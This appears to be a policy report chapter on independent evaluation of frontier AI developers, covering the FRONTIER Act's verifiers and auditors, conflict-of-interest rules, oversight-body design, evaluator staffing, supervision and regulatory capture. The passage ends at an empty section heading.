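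## Choosing the evaluators and auditors and keeping them independent

Proposals for "third-party assessment" involve at least three different jobs: testing a model, auditing the developer's compliance, and, for a licensed verifier, judging whether the developer's risk reduction is adequate. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal bills, executive actions and company proposals under that one phrase.

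A tester, a compliance auditor and a verifier can reach different conclusions about the same model. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a biology test on every new model and hold back any that scores above 80 percent. A tester finds that a new model scores 70 percent, and the compliance auditor confirms that the developer followed its own rule. But if a model that scores 60 percent can already guide a novice through the hardest steps of making a weapon, the developer has passed its audit and released a dangerous model. Only the verifier is responsible for checking whether 80 percent was a sensible limit.

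Legislatures have chosen different jobs for outside reviewers. Illinois chose compliance audits, and the FRONTIER Act would add a verifier for the largest developers. Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the Massachusetts Senate voted in July to have independent evaluators test the most capable models. The provision is part of an economic development bill whose House version has no equivalent, and the bill fails if the chambers don't agree by 5 January 2027.

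Each job could go to government staff, to a licensed private firm, or to an auditor that the developer hires without any licensing.

| Job | Government staff | Licensed private verifier | Auditor hired by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | Can use classified intelligence, but must compete with industry pay | Can pay more, but may lack classified information | Quick to arrange, but the developer can pick a lenient tester |
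| Auditing compliance | Workable, but uses scarce experts to check records | Workable, though a licence adds little | Good fit, because a second auditor can check the same records |
| Judging adequacy | No commercial conflict, but open to political pressure | Reasonable fit if developers don't control its income | Poor fit, because the developer pays for an opinion that is hard to disprove |

### Compliance audits

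Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would hire an auditor each year to report whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its framework, explain any material deviation, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough authority to apply it. The lead auditor would have to sign the report.

The bill requires auditors to use "generally accepted" auditing methods, but nobody has yet agreed on such methods for frontier AI. Khan found the same gap in OpenAI's blueprint, which assumes common audit standards and a pool of qualified auditors, neither of which really exists. Auditors can borrow a good deal from other fields. For example, if a framework includes a promise to run a ten-day biological test before each release, an auditor can compare the test logs with the release dates.

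The bill's timetable should also change, because developers must have a framework and hire their first auditor by the same date, one year after enactment. An auditor hired on that date may have no record of compliance to examine. The bill also sets no deadline for the audit report. Congress could require the first audit to cover the framework's first 12 months, with the report due three months later.

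The developer receives the compliance report before the government does, and has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Congress could require auditors to send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time, as verifiers must.

### How the FRONTIER Act would license verifiers

To apply for a licence, a firm would submit a plan to the Under Secretary that sets out:

- the benchmarks, technologies and methods it would use
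- how it would prescribe corrective action and check that the developer had taken it
- how its methods would keep up with changes in frontier models
- any subcontractors
- the technical qualifications of the people doing the work

Applicants propose their own methods, subject to minimum requirements in the rules. The Under Secretary can also take advice on licences from panels of experts in particular catastrophic risks.

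To grant a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry and that every element of its plan is "adequate to ensure" that the models it assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. No applicant could meet the second requirement if it is read literally, because a verifier can recommend safeguards but can't make a developer adopt them, and no existing method reliably rules out a dangerous capability. If the plan instead had to be "reasonably designed to determine whether" models meet the standard, an honest official could certify it.

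Very large developers would have to retain a verifier starting one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity to take on a client. If nobody qualifies, the duty never begins. If the Under Secretary uses the full 180 days allowed for the licensing rules and licenses a firm immediately afterwards, the duty would begin about 18 months after enactment.

A verifier may subcontract part of an assessment but remains responsible for all of it, and the subcontractor must meet the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality. The verifier's lead partner must certify that each report is accurate, omits nothing material and comes from a firm with no conflicts of interest.

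The Under Secretary must revoke a licence on finding any of the following:

- The verifier's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The verifier departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
- A material change compromises its independence from the industry.
- Models it has verified fail to achieve acceptable risk mitigation.
- New technology makes its methods obsolete.
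- It has failed to comply with its obligations under section 5.

When a model falls short, a verifier that reported the problem keeps its licence only if it also recommended adequate corrective action that the developer didn't take, and if no weakness in its own work caused the failure. This defence gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems in writing. It also gives them a reason to recommend every precaution they can think of, though a long list protects them only if it includes a measure that would have worked.

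The bill has no materiality test for revoking a verifier's licence for breach of section 5, so as written, a firm would lose its licence for filing a report one day late. Section 5 sets fines for developers but none for verifiers, which leaves revocation as the main sanction against them. The regulator will probably hesitate to use such a drastic sanction, especially if it would leave several developers without a verifier. Those developers could then face penalties of up to $1 million a day, since the bill gives them no grace period to find a replacement. The Under Secretary could soften this through the rules on corrective action, but Congress would do better to add fines and temporary suspension for verifiers and give developers 90 days to change verifiers.

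The bill also gives verifiers broad immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. The one exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which a victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A firm that was only careless would owe the victims nothing. Immunity makes it easier to attract firms to a business with potentially ruinous liabilities, but it leaves the threat of losing their licence as the main way to discipline them.

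The bill gives the verifier 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, but the period starts only when the verifier determines that the risk exists. A nervous verifier could therefore delay the referral by continuing to study the evidence. A drafter could instead start the period when the verifier has reasonable grounds to believe that such a risk exists. For other violations of section 5, the bill allows the verifier to contact the Attorney General but doesn't require it.

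The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the market for verifiers. It would count the licensed firms, assess their capacity and independence, identify barriers facing new firms, and recommend changes. The first report would be due within a year of enactment, about six months before the earliest date by which very large developers would have to retain a verifier. GAO could assess by then whether enough firms had applied, but it would have little of their conduct to judge.

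### Competing verifiers or government staff

Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a step towards a competitive market. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office quotes Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, in *What They're Saying*, a collection of statements supporting the bill. Freedman argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than legislation, and he wants competing verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". A firm that develops a better test could then use it without waiting for Congress, and the government could refuse to renew its confidence in firms whose methods fail.

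Other supporters stressed different advantages. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation said verifiers would let oversight evolve with the technology. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thought outside evaluation could build capacity quickly and make the government less reliant on improvised action by the executive branch. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date, but it did not argue for competition in its statement, and it asked Congress to clarify some of the auditing provisions.

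The weak point in Fathom's case is that if developers choose their verifiers, a verifier can win business with a more lenient report as well as with a better test or a lower price. Verifiers are also less accountable for outcomes than Freedman's phrase suggests, because the bill protects them from nearly all liability for a disaster.

A month before the FRONTIER Act appeared, Khan responded to OpenAI's similar plan for certified assessors by questioning the need for private firms. Governments usually license private assessors when there is too much work for officials. Khan's example is FedRAMP, the American programme for approving cloud services, which relies on accredited firms to examine many products. There are only roughly five frontier developers, so officials could do the assessments themselves. Khan thinks this could be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent, and would keep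 the work close to classified information. If new model versions and internal uses multiplied, the government could add private assessors later.

As a hypothetical example, if each of five developers needs a permanent team of 15 specialists, the government must recruit 75 people. That is difficult at public salaries, but 75 is a small number for a federal agency. If three private verifiers share the same five developers as clients, two firms have two clients each and the third has one. If the clients pay similar fees, losing one would cost a firm half or all of its income. A market this small offers little of the discipline that Fathom expects from competition, and it gives each developer a great deal of leverage over its verifier.

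Government staff can face political pressure. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre, which the article calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, raising concerns about their independence. An administration that wants a quick release, or has a grudge against a company, could influence a test without a formal instruction.

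Khan's argument for government testing is the stronger one, at least while there are so few developers. The tests need classified expertise, and another team can check the results by repeating them. Judging adequacy involves more discretion, so leaving it to officials whom a president can pressure is more dangerous. If a private verifier signed an opinion and attached the government testers' results, either side would find the record hard to suppress. This division of work works only if the developer doesn't control the verifier's income.

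### Who pays the auditor

The FRONTIER Act allows a developer to pay its compliance auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the audit's results. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. These rules prevent a developer from buying a favorable result outright, but it can still decline to rehire an auditor whose findings it dislikes. If an audit pays $3 million a year and the auditor hopes to keep the client for five more years, $15 million in future fees depends on the developer's willingness to rehire it.

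Section 5 requires the developer to "retain" a verifier but has no payment clause. It leaves conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's rules, which must require verifiers to report their funding sources and check their own staff and leadership for ties to the industry. If a verifier got all its income from two developers, disclosure would make that dependence public but wouldn't reduce it.

The best evidence on what changes an auditor's behaviour comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have private auditors measure their pollution, and the plants chose and paid those auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial of a different system, conducted with the state regulator.

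The trial covered 473 plants. The usual arrangement continued at 240 of them. The researchers chose the other 233 at random and made several changes there at once. They assigned auditors to plants at random, and a central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee. Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of about a fifth of the readings at the same pollution sources. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports matched these repeat measurements.

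Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulates, when 59 percent actually did. Many of their readings clustered just below the limit. The new system made auditors 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditing firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that incentives, rather than incompetence, explained most of the false readings. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters reduced theirs the most.

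The trial tested the changes as a package, so the separate effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurement are unknown. Central payment would be the easiest of the three to apply to frontier AI, because a government can collect fees from five developers as readily as from 500 factories.

Gujarat's use of repeat measurement also transfers to AI, at least for tests. The FRONTIER Act already lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings, but this power is discretionary, whereas Gujarat's checks were random. Suppose verifiers file ten reports a year and the government repeats the tests for two at random. If one firm writes four of the ten and slants them all, there is a two-in-three chance that the government rechecks at least one of them. To make rechecking possible, the developer must preserve the exact version of the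 model that the verifier tested.

Random assignment is much less effective at keeping auditors independent in a small market. An auditor randomly assigned to a plant in Gujarat had little reason to please it, because the auditor might never visit again. With three verifiers and five developers, each verifier can expect to work with the same developers repeatedly, and its staff may hope to be hired by them. Rotating verifiers too often would waste months of work, since each new team has to learn how the developer's systems operate.

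Judging whether a safeguard is adequate is the hardest part to reform in this way. Inspectors in Gujarat could check a reading by measuring the same chimney again, but two careful verifiers may disagree about a safeguard and have no measurement to settle the question. Paying them for accuracy would then mean paying them to agree with each other. A better check is to compare each opinion with later incidents and test results, though this takes years.

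Nguyen and colleagues compare evaluators paid by developers to credit-rating agencies, whose record shows how badly this usual arrangement can fail when the stakes are high. According to the official US inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis, 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its highest rating in 2006 were later downgraded. More competition didn't help. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as Fitch took business from the two larger agencies, those agencies' ratings became more generous and predicted defaults less well.

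In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to some of these securities. The final law replaced this with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the assignment system. Congress should therefore set the rules for assignment in the statute, before the firms concerned have a business to defend.

Changes under discussion for the latest version of the FRONTIER Act would have the government assign evaluators and guarantee them access to models. Trahan has announced a summary of the updated bill, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service, 19 November 2026). If the government picks the evaluator but the developer negotiates the evaluator's fee, the developer keeps some of its leverage. The bill also has to specify whether assignment applies to testers, compliance auditors, verifiers or all of them.

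The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a single clearinghouse to handle accreditation and funding and to protect evaluators' independence. It argues that safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. This is slightly overstated, because CAISI has also tested some models, though it did so under voluntary agreements with the developers.

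For verifiers, a drafter could combine the parts of the Gujarat system that suit a small market:

"The Under Secretary shall assign a licensed verifier to each very large frontier developer for a three-year term, and shall not assign the same verifier for two consecutive terms. The developer shall pay a fee, set by the Under Secretary before the term begins, into a fund from which the Under Secretary shall pay the verifier. Each year the Under Secretary shall have government staff or another verifier repeat the tests in at least one-fifth of assessment reports, selected at random."

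The cost would be modest. If a team of 15 costs $9 million a year, that is less than 0.3 percent of the $3.3 billion that a developer just inside the top tier spends on AI in an average year. However, the clause gives officials more influence over verifiers. An administration could punish an unwelcome report with a low fee or a poor assignment, so fees and assignments should be set in advance and published.

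### Conflict-of-interest rules and a small pool of experts

An evaluator paid by a neutral party may still own shares in a developer or want to work for one. Khan points out that a credible government evaluator has to hire from frontier laboratories, because hardly anyone else has the expertise. Movement of staff between government and the laboratories is therefore close to unavoidable, but OpenAI's blueprint proposes fast hiring without rules on recusal or cooling-off periods.

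The FRONTIER Act's section 4 ban on financial interests applies to the auditing firm. The audit report must disclose individual auditors' conflicts, but the section doesn't disqualify auditors who have them. An engineer who left a developer last month and still holds its shares could apparently join the team auditing it, as long as the report disclosed the conflict.

Article 3 of the European Commission's implementing regulation requires the Commission to consider whether an expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with a provider. The Commission must also consider earlier appointments as an evaluator and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Including "any other provider" is sensible because a rival could profit from a harsh report. Experts must declare their interests and remain independent throughout the appointment.

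These are factors to weigh, so a contract six months earlier doesn't automatically exclude an expert. A provider may object to an expert if it gives reasons. The Commission may end the appointment if changed circumstances cast serious doubt on the expert's independence, if the expert's security is inadequate, or if the provider's objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't qualify. The clause on objections cites the wrong paragraph of Article 3, though its meaning is clear enough.

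Under Article 4, the Commission chooses the expert itself. It can issue an open call, draw on a standing list compiled from such a call, use a public procurement procedure, or directly appoint a member of the AI Act's scientific panel. The provider has a right to object but no other role in the choice.

The European Medicines Agency, which relies on outside scientists to help assess drugs, is stricter. A scientist who currently works for a drug company or owns shares in one generally can't take part. Most past interests lead to restrictions for three years, and a past leading role in developing a drug can exclude a scientist from work on that drug for their whole term. The agency may still hear from a scientist with a conflict as an "expert witness", who answers questions but doesn't join the deliberations.

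Drug regulators can draw on thousands of doctors and academics. Suppose only 300 people in the world are qualified to evaluate a frontier model, and 150 of them worked for or contracted with a developer in the past year, and 240 in the past three years. A strict 12-month ban on anyone with such ties would leave 150 candidates, enough for the 75 posts in the earlier example. A three-year ban would leave 60, too few even if all of them accepted.

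A narrower ban would preserve more of the pool. If those 240 people were spread evenly among five developers, excluding each person only from assessing their own former employer would remove 48 candidates from any one assessment and leave 252. But a former employee of one developer could then assess its competitor. Mixed teams would reduce that risk, as would a ban on holding shares in any frontier developer. Former employees often own shares in private companies that they can't easily sell, so the rule would need to allow time to sell them or transfer them to an independent trustee. Excluded experts could still explain how a system works, as the medicines agency's expert witnesses do, without signing the findings.

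Rules about past jobs don't address an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer later. A two-year ban on joining a developer afterwards would, but many specialists would refuse a government post on those terms. The EU regulation has a milder rule for outside lawyers and technical experts who receive confidential access to the Commission's case file on a provider's behalf. They must notify the Commission if they join the provider or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end. Article 3 has no such rule for the Commission's own evaluators. Extending the notice requirement to them would deter few recruits, and the Commission could then recheck the work of anyone who moved to a company they had recently assessed.

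## Setting up the oversight body

Someone has to license verifiers and receive developers' incident reports. In the United States, both jobs would fall to a body that Congress has not yet created by law. The Commerce Department chose to set up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It renamed the centre, formerly the AI Safety Institute, in 2025 and could shrink or close it just as easily.

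### What a founding text must settle

The text that founds an oversight body must settle its legal form, mandate, budget, fees, and pay and hiring powers. It must also settle who appoints and removes the body's head, what rules the body can make, and how it handles staff conflicts of interest and classified findings. Three American texts from the summer of 2026 differ widely on these matters.

The U.S. House of Representatives' June discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have given CAISI a statutory basis and a regulatory role. The House Science Committee's narrower *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would create a similar centre with less money and no regulatory power. The committee advanced that bill on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced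 a month later, doesn't mention CAISI and gives most of the work to a new Under Secretary.

| | June discussion draft | AI Security and Innovation Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Centre in the Commerce Department | Centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology | An Under Secretary of Commerce, with no office named |
| Mandate | 27 listed duties, including licensing verifiers | Measuring risks, voluntary testing, support for voluntary standards | Making rules, licensing verifiers, receiving reports, keeping a register |
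| Head | Director appointed by the Secretary of Commerce | Director appointed by the Secretary, through an existing Under Secretary | Under Secretary appointed by the Secretary |
| Binding rules | On verifiers and fees | None | On frameworks, verifiers and modifications |
| Authorised budget | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | None |
| Fees | From verifiers and large developers, up to the centre's costs | None | From large developers, for the register only |
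| Special pay | Yes, for any number of experts | Yes, for up to 15 experts | None |
| Staff conflicts of interest | No special rules | No special rules | No special rules |
| Classified findings | Redactions from published reports | Classified evaluations by agreement | Redactions from published reports |
| End date | Three years after enactment | Five years after enactment | None |

None of the three texts mentions removal. In American law the power to appoint an official normally includes the power to dismiss them, so the Secretary could replace any of these officials at will.

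A long mandate can weaken a small body. The June draft lists 27 duties, including helping to detect AI-generated content and drawing up a list of occupations that need more training. Licensing verifiers is the twenty-fourth duty listed. A director short of staff would have to choose among these duties, and the draft gives no order of priority.

The June draft and the House Science text also share a confidentiality rule that suits only one of them. When a company shares information with the centre under the centre's listed duties, both texts bar any government from using it to regulate the activity concerned. This makes sense for the House Science text, whose centre relies on voluntary cooperation and has no power to regulate. But the centre in the June draft would also refer violations to the Attorney General. If it tested a model and found that the safeguards failed, the developer could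 argue that nobody may use the finding against it. A drafter who wants one body both to work with companies voluntarily and to refer violations should limit the rule to information that the law doesn't require the company to provide.

### A founding section and a line of definitions

The June draft and the FRONTIER Act differ most on money and staff. The June draft authorises $300 million over three years. Congress would still have to provide the money in a later spending law, but the authorisation gives the centre a figure to ask for. The fees would be more dependable, because the centre could spend them without waiting for Congress.

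The summary of the June draft by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan mentions salaries above the General Schedule, the standard federal pay scale. The draft ties its limit to the Vice President's official salary, about $290,000 a year. Experienced researchers at frontier laboratories can earn several times that, but the higher limit would let the centre compete with universities and smaller companies.

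The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent founding section. The bill text published by Trahan's office establishes the post only through an entry in the definitions, which refers to an Under Secretary "who shall be appointed by the Secretary". Yet the Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to write three sets of rules and open two confidential reporting channels, and would then have to review every incident report from a developer, settle disputes over redactions and revisit the framework rules every year. Existing Commerce funds and staff would have to cover nearly all of this, since the bill's only fees would pay for the register.

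The 180 days are also too short for ordinary rulemaking. The White House's regulatory review office may take up to 90 days to review a significant draft rule and another 90 to review the final version, and agencies usually allow the public 60 days to comment. Together these steps can take 240 days, not counting the time needed to write the rules and read the comments. Officials can move faster if the White House cooperates. But the bill sets no deadline for appointing the Under Secretary, so if the Secretary took four months to choose one, the appointee would have only about two months left.

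The June draft had a milder version of the same problem. The Secretary had 60 days to establish the centre and another three months to appoint its director. The director's reporting channels were due 180 days after enactment, which could leave about a month to build them.

Trahan's revised proposals of 19 November would instead create an Office of AI Security under a head confirmed by the Senate. That would give the office a firmer legal basis, give its head more standing within the government, and make it legally safer to let the head make final decisions. The Constitution lets a department head appoint "inferior" officers, but the Supreme Court has held that such officers must answer to someone the Senate has confirmed. An Under Secretary appointed by the Secretary can therefore make rules only if the Secretary can overturn them.

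Confirmation can take a long time. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and senators who disliked its design refused to confirm a director until July 2013. For the first 18 months the bureau had no director at all and could not use its new powers over companies other than banks. A drafter can plan for such a gap:

"An Office of AI Security is established in the Department of Commerce. The President shall appoint its Director, with the advice and consent of the Senate, for a five-year term. Until the first Director takes office, an official designated by the Secretary may exercise all of the Office's powers. If the President removes a Director, the President shall send Congress written reasons within 10 days."

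The statute also needs to authorise a budget and give the oversight body the power to hire staff. Otherwise, the body could have a confirmed director but no evaluators.

### An office, an agency or a licensing authority

An office in an existing ministry is the quickest to set up, because it can use the ministry's lawyers, buildings and payroll systems. The EU's AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI all began this way. In the United States, federal ethics law would also apply to the office's staff from the first day. That law makes it a crime for employees to work on matters in which they have a financial interest, and it limits the work they can do for companies after they leave.

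The disadvantage is that a minister who can dismiss the head of an office can also put pressure on it. This pressure can be informal. According to reports in November, Commerce officials had been asked to answer informally to a White House office. Congress could require any instruction about a particular model to be in writing and copied to the relevant committees, so that an official who wanted to suppress a test result would have to leave a record.

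An independent agency has more independence from ministers than an office within a department. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, has five members with staggered terms, and by statute the president may remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Drafters can no longer rely on this kind of protection. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down similar protection for the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and in June 2025 President Trump dismissed a nuclear commissioner without giving a cause. Drafters can still make an agency more independent by giving it its own income and a duty to report directly to Congress. However, creating an agency takes longer than adding an office to a department, and a new agency would compete with CAISI for the same few experts.

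Amodei favours an approach like aviation regulation, which is more about a regulator's powers than its legal form. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is part of the Transportation Department, but no airliner can enter service until the FAA certifies its design. A similar rule for AI would require developers to show that a model is safe enough.

Aviation also shows how much time and staff licensing requires. Certifying a new airliner design usually takes at least five years, whereas leading AI developers release models every few months. The FAA has never had enough engineers to examine every component itself, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. A congressional inquiry found in 2020 that the agency had delegated too much of this work on the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which had crashed, killing 346 people. An AI licensing authority with too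 few evaluators would be tempted to delegate too much as well, and its licence might then certify little more than the developer's own tests.

### The FINRA-style proposal

The industry would fund Hassabis's standards body, freeing it from the government's budget and pay limits. He models it on FINRA, a private organisation that writes rules for brokers, inspects them and disciplines them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, consider this kind of body a reasonable answer to a real coordination problem, but identify five questions it leaves open.

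Nguyen and colleagues begin with the oversight body's independence. FINRA tries to limit industry influence by requiring public board members to outnumber industry members. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which the public members' interests change and gradually pull the board away from public priorities. To reduce this risk, they would divide the work. Only neutral funding would be used to define "safe" and "tested". Companies could pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations, such as RAND for national security and the Center for Democracy and Technology for civil rights.

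The division is sound, but the proposal doesn't identify a source of neutral money. At least some of it would probably have to come from taxpayers, which would bring back the budget politics that industry funding was meant to avoid. Funding is also a harder problem here than at FINRA, which oversees more than 3,000 firms. If about five frontier developers shared the cost equally, each would provide about a fifth of the budget.

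National security is the second open question. An AI evaluator could discover a new way to attack a power grid, a kind of security-sensitive finding that no FINRA inspection has ever produced. The body would also be a prime target for spies, because it would have access to every leading developer's unreleased models. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a small group with security clearances inside the intelligence community, which would pass on information about real threats to improve the tests but would not write the tests. A founding text should therefore provide funding for clearances and secure computers from the start, since a new evaluator can wait months for a clearance.

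Nguyen and colleagues also ask whether others would accept the body's judgements. Allied governments might not trust an American organisation funded by American companies, and the public might not trust one that ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. They would therefore reserve seats for allies and public-interest groups and protect funding for rights assessments. Giving allies seats could conflict with their security advice, because some findings would be too sensitive to share with every ally on the board. One solution is to let allied representatives vote on standards but not see classified results. The wider mandate could also draw experts away from catastrophic risks unless it had a separate budget.

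The fourth question combines access and talent. Nguyen and colleagues would tie several years of company funding to guaranteed access, including to models used only internally. They would also build a profession, with stable careers and scholarships for people who agree to work in public service. Tying funding to access prevents a company from quietly withdrawing just one of them, but only a statutory duty could prevent it from withdrawing both.

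Finally, they ask how the body can certify anything while the science of measurement is immature. They recommend that it be open about how provisional its early results are, and that its charter require it to revise its methods regularly. This is hard to reconcile with the last stage of Hassabis's plan, in which a failed assessment would keep a model out of the US market. A developer denied entry could reasonably object that the decision rested on a provisional result.

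In the United States, a private body's power to exclude companies is vulnerable to legal challenge. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought the Constitution probably forbids a private organisation to make such a decision without government review. An industry-funded AI body that blocked a model would face the same objection, so a government official would have to review the refusal quickly, and would need technical staff to do it well. The SEC has no experts on biological weapons or on models escaping human control. Industry funding can pay for many of the evaluators, but the government would still need its own experts.

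### How many evaluators the work needs

Existing bodies give some idea of scale. In 2025, the European Commission put the AI Office's staff at more than 125, including lawyers, economists and policy staff. The UK institute reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff that year. Congress allowed CAISI's predecessor up to $10 million in fiscal year 2024. Of the three, only the AI Office can compel a developer to cooperate. The UK institute has a larger team of testers but relies on voluntary agreements for access to models.

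Suppose a regulator must complete 30 evaluations a year, and each takes eight people four weeks:

30 × 8 × 4 = 960 person-weeks

If each evaluator has 44 working weeks a year after holidays, training and illness, the regulator needs

960 ÷ 44 ≈ 22 evaluators

This is a minimum, because it assumes that models arrive evenly and that evaluators lose no time moving between tests. If five models arrive in the same month, testing them all at once takes 40 people. With 30 releases at random times through the year, there would be roughly a three-in-four chance of at least one month with five or more. Real releases may cluster more, since developers often respond to each other's launches.

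The table compares three staffing levels when five models arrive at the same time. It uses the cost of $600,000 a person, including overheads, assumed earlier for a private verifier's team. That figure may be high for a government office.

| Evaluators | Full teams at once | Weeks until all five tests are finished | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 20 | $9 million |
| 22 | 2 | 12 | $13.2 million |
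| 40 | 5 | 4 | $24 million |

The House Science Committee text would allow up to fifteen experts on special pay, one short of two full teams. Forty evaluators would cost more than that bill's entire $20 million budget but less than a quarter of the $100 million in the June draft. None of these figures includes the people who would license verifiers, read incident reports, write rules and defend them in court.

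A regulator staffed for its busiest month would have 40 people, and 30 evaluations would occupy them for only about 55 percent of their working time. They could use the rest to build new tests and repeat a sample of the verifiers' work. A regulator that can't afford this could borrow staff from national laboratories in a busy month, if they already had clearances and had trained together. Otherwise it would depend on whatever the law provides for missed deadlines.

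### Supervision

The staffing sum covers only the work of testing models as they arrive. Bank regulators' staff, by contrast, follow a large bank throughout the year, read its internal papers and raise concerns before anyone has broken a rule. Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that frontier AI needs the same approach, which he calls supervision. Supervision combines strong powers to gather information with discretion over how to act on it.

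Wills would start with a statute that forbids certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless the developer submits to supervision. The developer would send regular reports on its work, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could ask for more documents, interview employees and observe internal meetings. At first they might do little more than spread good practice among developers. If they found a serious risk, they could require changes, delay a release or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's licence.

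This approach lets the government learn a great deal before it has to write detailed rules. Supervisors would also see how developers use unreleased models, which a test tied to public release can miss. A company that knows it will be treated more leniently if it is candid has a reason to report problems early.

Supervision gives officials a lot of power. Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore supports it only when no other form of regulation can achieve the objective, the objective matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision can achieve the objective. The article concludes that frontier AI meets all three conditions. The case on the first two is reasonable, since tests are too immature for detailed rules and compensation after the event can't undo a catastrophe. The third depends on staff. An office with 15 experts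 could read five developers' reports, but it would struggle to attend their meetings and test their models as well.

The FRONTIER Act splits supervision among several parties. Licensed verifiers have continuous access to the developers, the Under Secretary reads their reports and can order extra assessments, and the Secretary of Commerce alone can suspend a model. The Secretary must first consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need their agreement. King considers the department's limited role a strength because it lets the bill draw on the greater expertise and capacity of private specialists. But the officials would know the developers mainly through other people's reports. If a verifier sent an urgent warning, they would have to judge it without having worked inside the company, and perhaps without anyone able to repeat the test.

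### Capture

Officials who spend years supervising a company may come to see its problems as the company does, or avoid offending a possible future employer. Wills considers such capture a particular danger where companies pay far more than the government, as they do in AI. He also warns that supervisors could act arbitrarily, use their powers too aggressively, leave companies unsure how to comply, and become a target for hackers.

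The American savings bank Washington Mutual shows how capture can keep a regulator from acting even when it has all the information it needs. The bank's main supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the institutions it oversaw. A Senate inquiry reported in 2011 that Washington Mutual had provided 12 to 15 percent of the office's revenue. The office's examiners found more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008, yet the office took no enforcement action until 2008, the year the bank collapsed. Congress abolished the office in 2010.

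A frontier AI regulator funded equally by five developers would get 20 percent of its revenue from each, a larger share than the Office of Thrift Supervision ever received from Washington Mutual. A developer could not switch to another federal regulator, as some American banks did, but it could threaten to challenge its fees in court or lobby Congress to cut them. Congress can reduce this leverage by putting the fee formula in the statute and letting the Treasury cover any shortfall while a dispute continues.

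The examiners at Washington Mutual found the problems, but their superiors didn't act. A duty to respond would be a useful safeguard for an AI regulator. If an examiner recorded a serious deficiency and the developer hadn't fixed it within 60 days, the head of the office would have to either start enforcement or give an inspector general written reasons for not doing so. Bank regulators also rotate the examiners who lead their teams at the largest banks, typically every few years. With only five developers, rotating examiners would soon have worked with all of them, so the written record would probably offer more protection than rotation.

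Capture by companies and pressure from politicians call for partly different remedies. Funding an office through company fees protects it from a hostile budget committee but makes it depend on the industry. A director whom the Secretary can easily dismiss may resist pressure from companies better than pressure from the White House. A drafter who fears both problems could give the office broad powers to collect information from the start but keep its discretion narrow at first, requiring written reasons for every intervention and allowing a quick appeal. Providing information would still burden companies, and their secrets would need protection. But misusing access to a document does less damage than misusing the power to stop a release, and Congress could widen that power once the office had a track record.

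## Specifying dedicated funding for safety research

A regulator can apply only the tests and safeguards that someone has already developed. Some gaps in frontier AI regulation, such as the lack of an accepted way to measure loss of control, exist because the research hasn't been done, and that research needs funding. Bengio and colleagues called for at least one-third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, noting that only an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. That figure is a poor guide to spending, because companies keep much of their research private.

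### What "one-third" leaves open

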